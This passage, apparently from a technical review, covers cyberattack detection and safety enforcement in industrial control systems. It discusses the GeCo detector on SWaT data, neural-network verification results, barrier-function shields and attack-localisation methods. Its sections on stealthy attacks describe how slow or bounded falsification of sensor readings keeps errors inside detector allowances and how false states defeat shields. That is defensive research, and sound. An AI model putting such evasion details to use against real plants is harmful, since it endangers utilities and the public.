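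In operation, GeCo keeps a running sum of the prediction errors for each channel, much like PID-Piper's monitor on a drone:

Cᵢ(t) = max(0, Cᵢ(t−1) + |xᵢ(t) − x̂ᵢ(t)| − δᵢ)

GeCo sets the allowance δᵢ to the average training error plus one standard deviation. It sets the alarm threshold to the highest sum reached in training multiplied by a safety factor, which was 1.42 for SWaT. It also caps the sum so that an alarm ends soon after the attack does.

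Every channel has its own equation, sum and threshold, so every alarm can be traced to a specific sensor or actuator. The common neural design has only one averaged score for the whole plant.

Short equations alone do not give this advantage. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) also fits a linear model to recorded data, but the model's internal state variables need not correspond to anything an engineer can measure, and the method combines the errors of all channels into a single score before comparing that score with a threshold.

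### The tank equation at work

For the first tank in SWaT, Wolsing and colleagues report that GeCo found this equation:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The level is in millimetres and the flows are in the units of the flow meters. An engineer can check each term. The level stays constant without flow, inflow raises it and outflow lowers it. The two flow coefficients are almost equal, as they should be, because both flows change the level of the same tank. The last term is probably a trace of noise. This is the equation that Adepu and Mathur wrote by hand, with α at about 0.19.

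Suppose the level is 600 mm, the inflow 2.5 and the outflow 2.0. (These readings and the alarm settings below are invented.) The prediction for the next second is

600 + 0.480 − 0.394 + 0.009 = 600.095 mm

If the sensor then reports 600.2 mm, the error is 0.105 mm. With an allowance of 0.3 mm, the running sum stays at zero.

In one recorded attack on SWaT, the attacker made the reported level rise by 1 mm every second. With the same flows, the equation predicts a rise of only 0.095 mm between readings, so the error is 0.905 mm every second. GeCo subtracts the allowance and adds the remaining 0.605 to the sum each time. If the threshold is 6, GeCo raises an alarm after ten seconds, when the reading is about 9 mm too high. The operator can confirm from the two flow meters that so little extra water could not have raised the level that fast.

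The equation also catches a false reading that looks normal. Adepu and Mathur describe an attacker who freezes the reported level at 790 mm while a pump empties the tank and eventually runs dry. A common rule for SWaT requires the pumps to be off when the level is below 490 mm, but the reported level never falls that low. With no inflow and an outflow of 2.5, the tank equation predicts a fall of 0.48 mm per second. Because the reported level stays constant, the sum passes 6 after 33 seconds.

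An attacker who falsifies a reading slowly can still avoid detection. If the false reading differs from the prediction by only 0.2 mm per second, the error stays within the allowance and the sum stays at zero. Because each prediction starts from the last reported level, the reading can be wrong by 720 mm after an hour. Wolsing and colleagues argue that most channels depend on one another, so an attacker would have to falsify nearly all of them consistently to stay hidden. This makes large falsifications harder to hide, but it does not help when every error stays within its allowance.

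### GeCo against other detectors and expert rules

Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five other detectors. SIMPLE combines four plain heuristics. Invariant searches recordings for statements that are always true. TABOR learns a diagram of timed states and uses a probabilistic model to link sensors to actuators. PASAD measures how far new readings depart from the patterns in the training data. Seq2SeqNN, a neural network, predicts the next readings. The team used SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL. BATADAL comes from a municipal water network and has one reading per hour. Each cell below gives the F1 score, the share of attacks detected and the number of false alarms.

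| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.86, 86%, 4 | 0.48, 79%, 0 | 0.64, 90%, 8 | 0.82, 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE | 0.78, 75%, 18 | 0.50, 64%, 8 | 0.55, 88%, 4 | 0.47, 71%, 4 |
| TABOR | 0.78, 56%, 27 | 0.27, 57%, 3 | 0.09, 46%, 4 | 0.13, 14%, 2 |
| Invariant | 0.81, 86%, 182 | 0.35, 43%, 2 | 0.16, 50%, 12 | 0.34, 100%, 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 0.18, 75%, 36 | 0.21, 64%, 7 | 0.06, 26%, 14 | 0.10, 14%, 1 |
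| PASAD | 0.45, 44%, 14 | 0.20, 36%, 3 | 0.05, 16%, 51 | 0.29, 79%, 32 |

Across eight measures and four datasets, GeCo had the best or joint best result in 23 of 32 comparisons. It did least well on WADI, where its F1 was slightly below that of SIMPLE. The false-alarm counts are somewhat lenient because they leave out any alert within 60 seconds of an attack.

These results suggest that a good detector does not have to be complex. Even SIMPLE had a higher F1 than the neural network on all four datasets. In *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, a dissertation that includes GeCo, Wolsing (2026) complains that the field favours complex methods with little justification. However, the table contains only one neural detector, from 2020, so it does not show that GeCo would beat today's best networks.

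The choice of safety factor also matters. It was between 1.3 and 1.5 on three datasets but 8.02 on HAI. The team recommends starting at about 1.5, but operators of a plant with no recorded attacks would find it hard to judge whether a much higher value was safe.

The comparison with human experts covers only SWaT, because few sets of expert rules come with comparable results. Wolsing and colleagues gathered 63 published rules, dropped 14 duplicates and 16 rules that caused many false alarms, and ran the remaining 33 together as one detector.

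| Detector on SWaT | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 86% | 4 |
| 33 expert rules | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 53% | 3 |

The rules were almost as precise as GeCo but missed nearly half of the attacks, so their main weakness was what the experts had left out. Rules written by a single team to cover the whole plant might do better than rules collected from separate papers, but they would also take more time to write.

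Less evidence comes from outside the original team. Park, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *XPhysICS*, ran the published GeCo code unmodified on data from other simulated plants. They checked whether the code could process the data and did not compare its performance with other detectors'. They also caution that the large offsets they injected may be easier to detect than gradual changes.

### Whether engineers could use the alarms

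GeCo's equations also form a map of the plant, in which a line joins two channels if one appears in the other's equation. Across the four datasets, the alarms were on average half a step on this map from the point of attack, and often exactly at that point. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a pressure meter. GeCo flagged that meter and the level of the tank after it, which narrowed the search to a small part of the plant.

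To find out whether people could use this information, Wolsing and colleagues interviewed six professionals from the energy, manufacturing, maritime, automotive and IT security sectors. Each saw alarms from three attacks and one false alarm, all from the part of SWaT around the first tank. They misread only one of the 18 attack cases. The false alarm was harder to identify. Three participants recognised it, and two others said they could not find an attack.

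The interview results are encouraging but limited. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts, chose a process that is easy to understand, and had no comparison group that received another detector's alarms. We therefore cannot tell from the interviews how much of the success came from GeCo's equations and how much from having only a handful of components to consider.

### Processes that do not fit a template

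Unlike a neural network, GeCo can only find a relationship if it has a suitable template. Its two built-in templates do not describe the mixing of hot and cold water, for example. In a mixing tank, the change in temperature depends on the share of new water and on the difference in temperature:

change = constant × new water / (water in tank + new water) × (inflow temperature − tank temperature)

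After the researchers added a template of this form, GeCo identified the right sensors in the HAI recording and fitted the constants without help, but writing the template required knowing the physics of mixing.

When GeCo cannot find a good equation for a channel, that channel tends to cause false alarms. Wolsing and colleagues suggest ignoring the channel at first or writing a new template. Ignoring it creates a blind spot, while writing a template brings back some of the expert work that GeCo was meant to replace. They argue that a detector only needs to predict one short step ahead, for which a rough approximation is often enough. In support, they tested GeCo without adding templates on the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a chemical plant with 41 measured values. GeCo detected all five attacks without a false alarm.

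The exhaustive search is slow in large plants. On a machine with 128 processor threads, training took 15 hours for SWaT and 47 days for WADI, which has 122 usable channels. Engineers can shorten the search by listing which channels belong together, but they may then exclude a real connection they did not know about. On BATADAL, training on a tenth of the recording also cut training time by 84% and lowered F1 by only 0.002.

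A readable equation can also be misleading. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out that a transparent model trained to minimise prediction error does not necessarily capture causes. GeCo chooses among thousands of equations by error alone, so it could pick one that uses a channel merely correlated with the right one. But because the model is readable, an engineer who finds a pH meter in the equation for a tank level can question it and correct the model.

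### When readings become labels

Some readable models replace equations with a diagram of the plant's normal states and the transitions between them. To build one, the software must *discretise* continuous readings, or sort them into a few labelled bins. If it labels every tank level between 500 and 800 mm "medium", an attacker can change a reading from 510 to 790 mm without changing the label, and the detector cannot detect the change. Discretising can also hide extreme values. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) sorts the sizes of network messages into four bins and clips extreme values, so a slightly oversized message and an enormous one can get the same label.

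Lenz, Raab and colleagues wanted a single model of both a plant's physical process and its network traffic. Their study from RWTH Aachen University, *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026), used process mining, which reconstructs a plant's usual sequence of events from its logs. Help Net Security's article on the study, *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, tells buyers of detectors that the best way to choose bins for the data depends on the measure of success, and that they cannot know which measure a vendor has optimised.

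One of the binning methods the researchers tested uses quantiles, which put roughly equal numbers of readings in each bin. It gave an accuracy of 0.77 and a precision of 0.71, but a recall that rounds to zero. A detector that flags almost nothing can have a high accuracy because most readings are normal. Binning by k-means, which groups similar values, reached a recall of 0.16. The researchers had data with labelled attacks to guide their choice, but a working plant would not. They tested research methods, not commercial products, so the warning to buyers is the news article's own inference.

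GeCo avoids this problem because it works with the continuous readings. Hand-written rules have a milder form of it, because a rule about levels below 490 mm treats 491 and 800 mm alike. A closed model is not an easy alternative either. Lenz and colleagues tried a detector based on a large language model to avoid setting such parameters by hand, but it raised almost constant alerts on most parts of SWaT, and nobody could reconstruct why.

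A model of the physical process also provides little information about attacks on the network. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, compared GeCo with three other detectors on recordings from a water-distribution testbed, using a version of recall designed for prolonged events. GeCo had the best overall score, 0.62. For denial-of-service attacks, which flood or block communication, it scored 0.55, while a detector that monitors only the timing of network packets scored 0.87. The overall ranking needs some caution because Henze is one of GeCo's creators and recall does not count false alarms.

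### From a named sensor to a response

GeCo can identify a faulty sensor, but it has no recovery controller, so the plant's ordinary controller keeps acting on the false reading. In the interviews, participants had to supply the response. They proposed checking the real water level, or switching pumps and valves to see whether the readings changed as expected.

The equations could help to repair a reading. The tank equation can estimate later levels from the last trusted level and the two flow meters. If inflow and outflow are both 2.5, the small mismatch in the equation's coefficients shifts the estimate by about 13 mm an hour, which an operator could probably tolerate. Wolsing and colleagues did not test this use, and it would fail if the attacker had also falsified the flow meters.

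Engineers can also use a readable rule to block dangerous commands. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests overriding any manual command to open SWaT's inlet valve when the reported tank level is above its high mark. For a similar attack on another valve, it adds that the plant would need another mechanism to ensure the level reading is trustworthy. If an attacker falsifies the reading so that a full tank appears nearly empty, the rule will not block the command to open the valve.

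## The case for proof and enforced safety limits

A rule that keeps the inlet valve shut when a tank is full works whether or not anyone understands the software that tries to open it. For this reason, some critics of black boxes accept an unreadable network, provided that someone has proved what it cannot do or that a simpler mechanism can overrule it at the safety limit. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the second option as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it controls the machine only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions still hold.

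The first option is verification, a proof that covers every input in a stated set. Testing cannot replace it, because even a single input that ranges from −1 to 1 has too many possible values to test them all.

### Why even a tiny network is awkward to verify

A common building block of neural networks is the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Two of them make a very small network:

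y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

Suppose the safety requirement is that y must never be negative. The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point in the network. The first unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and the second something between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they do not prove the requirement. y could reach −1 only if x were −1 at the first unit and 1 at the second. This is impossible because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic does not track that connection.

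Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 1. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. Since y is never negative in either half, the proof is complete.

The split helped because the second unit was undecided: some inputs in the range switch it on and others switch it off. The first unit needed no split, since x + 1 is never negative here. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, and twenty can produce about a million. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and are a standard test for verifiers, have 300 units each. If all 300 were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

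The best current tools avoid most of this work by using sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. It follows that

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2

which is never negative in this range, so a single line proves the requirement without any split. In larger networks the lines fit less tightly. The tools then compute bounds, set aside every region where the bounds already prove the requirement, split the remaining regions and start again, a procedure known as branch and bound. It ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or with a timeout.

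### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same networks and requirements using hardware of equal cost. Each *instance* consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout scores zero and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools and 16 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances. It won again the next year, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%) across 24 main benchmarks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Of the instances it solved that year, it proved the requirement in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.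 Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The table gives the winner's 2026 results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a drone stable | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
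| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| ml4acopf | Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | Classifying images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Whether a network can be verified does not depend on size alone. The winner proved all 18 requirements for a network with 138 million parameters but finished fewer than two-thirds of those for vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

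The overall figure of 94% somewhat overstates α,β-CROWN's performance, because almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark of small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91%. An instance also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the requirement. For the traffic-sign networks, every solved instance was a counterexample, and no tool proved that any requirement held.

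Many of the requirements are also modest. For the vision transformers, a proof means that the label chosen for one image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. It doesn't show that the network is accurate, and the two networks in this benchmark classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Training for proofs against larger changes can reduce accuracy. One image classifier, trained to be easier to verify against changes of 2/255, had an accuracy of 84%, and verifiers could certify its answer for 66% of test images. A network with the same architecture, trained for changes of 8/255, had an accuracy of 57%, and verifiers could certify its answer for 35%.

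The benchmark closest to an attack detector comes from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Its networks take a window of measurements from several sensors and predict how long an aircraft component will last. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. One type of requirement limits how much the prediction may change when 2 to 16 of those inputs shift by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Current verifiers can therefore probably check a detector of similar size and design. The results are weaker evidence for LSTMs, which PID-Piper and ARMOR use, because LSTMs are not among the network types listed for the benchmarks.

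### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs of their own. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result on the main benchmarks. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so the number of false proofs is lower. The winner's only error came on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from the usual search methods.

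A verification result can be wrong even when no other tool contradicts it. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received a perfect score because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 proofs are sound.

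Rounding also causes trouble, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a requirement on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling, and from 0 to 19 for NNV. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting near misses count against another tool's proof. They eventually want each tool to output a proof that can be checked separately. Until then, an engineer who relies on a "proved" verdict has to trust the verifier's code.

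### Nobody has agreed what "detects every attack" means

A verifier needs a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The rule "never output a climb command above 120 m" specifies both. "Detects every attack" has no agreed formal statement and, taken literally, is impossible to satisfy. If an attacker replays the exact readings of an ordinary day, a detector that receives only those readings cannot distinguish the attack from normal operation.

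Engineers can write narrower requirements. For the hovering drone, they could require the score to exceed the threshold whenever the altimeter reading differs from the network's prediction by more than 5 m, for every combination of the other readings within stated ranges. A verifier could try to prove that this holds, but the result would cover only one kind of overt attack on one sensor, and someone would have to justify the choice of 5 m.

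The requirement that verifiers usually check could even help an attacker evade a detector. Suppose engineers prove that no change of up to 0.3 m in the altimeter readings can push a normal window over the threshold. This protects operators from false alarms caused by noise, but it also proves that an attacker can falsify those readings by up to 0.3 m without raising an alarm. None of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026 involves detecting attacks on a plant or vehicle, so the high share of problems solved in the competition is little evidence of how well verifiers would do on this one.

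### From the network to the closed loop

A proof about a network covers one pass from input to output. In a running machine, each output changes the physical state, which changes the next input, so a sequence of individually acceptable commands can still end in a crash. Some tools calculate, step by step, which states the network and machine can reach together. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees usually cover only a limited period, and that the tools slow down rapidly as the period or the system grows.

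Their alternative is compositional verification, which divides the proof in two. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world and Φ the requirement on the whole system. Engineers look for a simpler requirement ψ on the network alone, such that

ψ(N) is true, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural-network verifier proves the first part. The second part consists of equations and ordinary code, with no network, so people can prove it with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. If engineers retrain the network, they only need to prove the first part again.

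Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The network receives the latest position reading s₂ and the one before it, s₁, and outputs a change in velocity. The requirement ψ is

|output + 2s₂ − s₁| < 1.25, whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the road's centre

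The output must therefore stay close to s₁ − 2s₂. If it equalled that value exactly and the sensor were perfect, almost all the terms in the equations of motion would cancel, and the car's next position would equal the latest change in wind speed. The proof assumes that this change is at most 1 and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. The network's deviation from the ideal output adds less than 1.25. Sensor error adds at most 0.75, because an error in s₂ counts twice and an error in s₁ once. The total is below 3, so the next reading is within 3.25 and the same argument applies at every later step.

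The team proved this result in four theorem provers, using a language called Vehicle to state ψ once for both the verifier and the provers. In one of the provers, they also proved unlimited-time safety for a medical device whose physics follows differential equations. Both results concern models of a machine, and the proofs don't cover any mismatch between the model and the real machine. LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark in the table, illustrates this gap because its designers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them.

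### Verifying selected components

Zheng and colleagues take the division further for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. They doubt that anyone can usefully prove a whole foundation model correct, and propose verifying the parts whose correctness people can state and check independently.

One target for verification is the components' *contracts*, which set out what each component may assume and what it must then deliver. A camera system might guarantee a maximum position error as long as visibility meets a stated minimum, and the planner's guarantee can then rely on that maximum. Other targets are the interfaces between components and the software that converts information from one form to another. A conversion error can produce a correctly formatted message that makes all later reasoning wrong, for instance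 by attaching a distance to the wrong object. If these parts are verified, engineers could replace a learned component without verifying the whole system again, provided the new one meets the same contract and interface requirements.

The proposal is a research agenda and includes no experiment showing how much of a real system engineers could cover this way. Security is a particular difficulty because a contract may assume that the sensors meet a certain quality, and a sensor attack breaks that assumption. Investigators can still use the contract to see which guarantees no longer apply, but it does not keep the machine safe by itself.

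### What official bodies ask of learned components

The joint guidance on industrial control from CISA and ASD's ACSC rests more on judgement than on proof. Its warning about bypassed safety processes is consistent with the argument for keeping safety limits outside the neural network.

Aviation has a stronger tradition of proof because a manufacturer needs approval before a new product can fly. Collins Aerospace, in its benchmark description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, states that safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to win that approval. It also calls assessing a trained network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a joint technical report on formal methods for "learning assurance".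 Collins's statement about approval is a supplier's account of what authorities expect, so it carries less weight than a rule from the authorities.

### Shields and barrier functions

Runtime enforcement does not require proving anything about the network. In the Simplex architecture, an older form of it, a simple verified controller takes over from a complex one. A *shield* intervenes less. It leaves the learned controller in charge but rejects or changes individual commands that would take the machine out of its safe region. A shield checks each command just before the machine carries it out, unlike methods that write STL requirements into a reward or project a model's output onto what a specification allows.

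Many shields rely on a *control barrier function*, a formula B that turns the machine's state into one number. B is zero or negative in the safe region and positive outside it. For a drone with a minimum altitude of 10 m, it could be

B = 10 − altitude

At 14 m, B is −4. The shield then limits how fast B may rise:

rate of change of B ≤ −ζB

Here ζ sets how strictly the shield limits descent. With ζ = 0.5 per second, the drone may descend at up to 2 m/s when it is at 14 m, at 0.5 m/s when it is at 11 m, and not at all at 10 m. If a network commands a descent of 3 m/s at 14 m, the shield reduces it to 2 m/s. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the drone can change its vertical speed instantly. The guarantee depends on the formula, the model of the drone and the measured altitude, so nobody has to understand why the network commanded the descent.

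Enforced safety limits can be too cautious. A shield built for the worst case may block useful manoeuvres, and a limit that accounts for large disturbances may leave no permissible command.

### A detector that misses no dangerous actuator attack

Barrier functions can also detect attacks. *Control Barrier Function-Based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas) considers an attacker who can set some of a machine's actuators to any value. It avoids having to define "every attack" by counting an attack as adversarial only if it can force the machine out of its safe region whatever the unaffected actuators do. The proof holds even if attacks that cannot do this go undetected.

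During an attack, the software does not know what the compromised actuators are really doing, so it cannot calculate how fast B is changing from the commands. It estimates the rate from two measurements taken a short time τ apart:

estimated rate = (B now − B a time τ ago) / τ

If the second derivative of B never exceeds η in size, the estimate is wrong by at most ητ/2, so the detector raises an alarm at the edge of the safe region whenever the estimated rate is above −ητ/2. For example, if τ is 0.001 seconds and η is 10 (an invented value), the threshold is −0.005. If the estimate is at or below −0.005, the true rate cannot be positive, so the machine is not leaving the safe region. Any adversarial attack therefore triggers the alarm by the time it starts to push the machine across the edge.

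The drawback is false alarms, because a drone that hovers legitimately right at its limit has a rate of zero and triggers the detector. For practical use, Garg and colleagues start checking in a strip inside the edge and allow a small positive rate there, which shrinks over time.

The proof of detection assumes that engineers know the machine's equations, that everything the equations leave out stays below a known bound, and that the software measures the true state. The guarantee of recovery also assumes that engineers know in advance which actuators an attacker can reach and how long an attack can last. The remaining actuators must be able to keep the machine safe near the edge of the safe region, whatever the attacker does with the others.

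The team tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with one vulnerable motor. Without the detector, the drone crashed. With it, the drone hovered close to its target of 5 m but could no longer control the direction it faced. With the group's earlier controller, which always assumed that the motor was under attack, the drone crashed even when there was no attack, so always assuming an attack is not necessarily safer. The team tested only one simulated scenario, and neither the detector nor the controller contains a neural network. The guarantee also relies on a known physical model, which many plants lack.

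### Enforcing the limit on a false state

The central objection to shields is that the state they measure may be wrong. The shield in the drone example computes B from the altimeter. Suppose a stealthy attacker has brought the drone down to 10 m while the altimeter still reports 20.1 m. The shield correctly applies its rule to the false altitude, calculates B as −10.1, and permits a descent of about 5 m/s, although the drone is already at its limit. A barrier-function detector using the same altimeter would also raise no alarm, because the reported altitude is well above the limit. Garg and colleagues leave sensor attacks to future work. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a runtime monitor is only as valid as the representations through which it observes the machine.

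One answer is to allow for sensor error in the proof, as Daggitt and colleagues do with their limit of 0.25. This works for noise, but an attacker need not stay within the limit. Suppose the car's network follows the ideal formula exactly and an attacker adds an offset to the position sensor that grows slowly to 5 units. By the same equations, the readings stay within 1 unit of the centre, while the car ends up between 4 and 6 units to one side. If the road's edge is 3 units from the centre, the car has left the road. The network has met its requirement ψ throughout and the theorem is still true, but the theorem's assumption about the sensor no longer holds.

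A detector could in principle supply the missing limit by guaranteeing that it catches every falsification above a certain size. This is difficult because a limit on the error at each step does not limit the total error, as GeCo's allowance for the water tank shows.

Another answer is to stop using the suspect readings. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, presents a method that responds to an alarm by estimating the machine's state from stored data that predate the attack and the commands issued since. The estimate is a probability distribution over possible states, because wind, noise and modelling errors accumulate. A recovery controller then looks for the sequence of commands most likely to bring the machine quickly into a target region, carries out the first command, updates the estimate and calculates again.

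The team proved that this method always finds a sequence with the promised properties if the target is a strip, such as a band of altitudes. Earlier methods with guarantees sometimes found no solution because they had to allow for every disturbance within a fixed bound. The newer guarantee is weaker in one respect, since it is for the highest achievable probability of reaching the target, not certainty. It also assumes intact actuators, an uncompromised recovery controller and a working detector. If the attack began before the oldest stored data, the calculation starts from a false state, and if the detector never fires, the calculation does not start.

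Engineers can also design a shield to work when some of its inputs are false. In *RAA-LEC*, a Purdue University project, Xiong describes shields for learned controllers that receive deliberately altered states. The method treats both the controller and the environment as black boxes, so it needs no equations. Xiong reports that it was effective in experiments with an F-16's navigation loop and humanoid robots. These experiments support the method only for the states tested, so they don't provide the guarantee for all states that makes shields appealing.

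In a waterworks, the simplest protection may be a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full. The switch does not depend on the level sensor, the detector or the network, so falsifying the sensor does not disable it. A drone has fewer such options because its altitude, speed and position all reach the controller through sensors that an attacker may be able to influence. Any guarantee about its true altitude still depends on a detector flagging false readings, or on at least one source of altitude that the attacker cannot reach.

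## Whether explaining an alarm finds the attacked component

An operator who knows which sensor or actuator an attacker has tampered with can isolate it, check it by hand and keep the rest of the plant running. If an explanation reliably named that component, a utility would lose much less by using a detector whose workings nobody can interpret. Rudin objects that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. For attacks on plants, researchers can measure how often explanations name the wrong component, because SWaT and WADI include records of which components were manipulated.

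### Four ways to rank the components

The simplest way to explain an alarm is raw-error ranking. The detector already has a residual for every channel, so the software ranks the channels by squared residual, largest first.

Attribution methods instead score how much each input contributed to the model's output. A saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the anomaly score S would change if one input xⱼ changed slightly. In the version that Fung and colleagues use,

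saliency of input j = xⱼ × ∂S/∂xⱼ

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, such as the plant's average normal state. It moves from b to x in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

integrated gradient of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂S/∂xⱼ between b and x

These values add up to the difference in score between the two states, which saliency values generally do not.

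SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. It then averages each input's effect over all possible orders, or a sample of them. SHAP explains a single output, so Fung and colleagues apply it to the network's prediction for the channel with the largest error.

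### How a false level reading produces an error at the flow meter

Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading of a tank at 1 (full) while a pump, with a reported status of 1 (on), drains it. The tank runs dry, and the flow meter behind the pump correctly drops to 0. A very small detector expects the level and the pump status to repeat their last values, and predicts the flow as 2 × level × pump, which is 2. The residuals are 0 for the level, 0 for the pump and −2 for the flow. If the score is the sum of the squared residuals, it is 4, and all of it comes from the flow meter. (The numbers are invented.)

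The table shows what each method makes of this alarm, with an empty tank and a stopped pump as the baseline.

| Component | Attacked | Raw error | Saliency | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Yes | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Pump | No | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Flow meter | No | 4 | – | – | – |

Raw-error ranking puts the flow meter first, although the meter's reading is true. The three attribution methods do better because they trace the error back to the inputs behind the prediction, but they give the level sensor and the pump equal scores. No method could break this tie from these three readings alone, because a false pump status or a broken flow meter would produce the same numbers as a false level.

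A real plant has more channels that could show which component was attacked, but as an attack spreads through the process, more of them also deviate from their predicted values.

### What happened when researchers checked every attack

Early results looked promising because they covered few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai, whose work Fung and colleagues review, examined the one to four channels with the largest errors and found the right location in eight of ten SWaT attacks. They did not evaluate the dataset's other attacks. Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks, both from a different dataset.

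Fung and colleagues tested five detectors and eight attribution methods on 156 manipulations, counting each component changed in an attack separately. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. Two of the detectors, a linear autoregressive model (AR) and PASAD, model each channel independently. The other three are neural networks, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM).

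The table gives the results of raw-error ranking at the first alarm. The average rank is the position of the attacked component divided by the number of channels, so 0 is best and a random order would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Attacked component first | In first 5 | In first 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.30 |
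| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.17 |

The neural networks located attacks better than the simpler detectors, probably because they model how channels affect one another. On average, though, they still ranked the attacked component roughly seventh to tenth among SWaT's 51 channels. The percentages also exclude attacks the detector missed. With the CNN, an operator would have received an alarm and found the right component at the top of the list for 40 of the 156 manipulations, or about a quarter.

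The attribution methods did even worse on the attacks, although they had done well in an artificial test. In that test, the team changed one channel by two standard deviations in a window where the network otherwise made no error. For the CNN on SWaT, the saliency map and SHAP gave the changed channel an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 for raw-error ranking. On the attacks, raw errors gave the CNN its best average rank, 0.19, compared with 0.22 for SHAP, 0.25 for LEMNA (a method that fits a simpler model to the network's responses) and 0.26 for the saliency map.

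### Why the moment of the alarm matters

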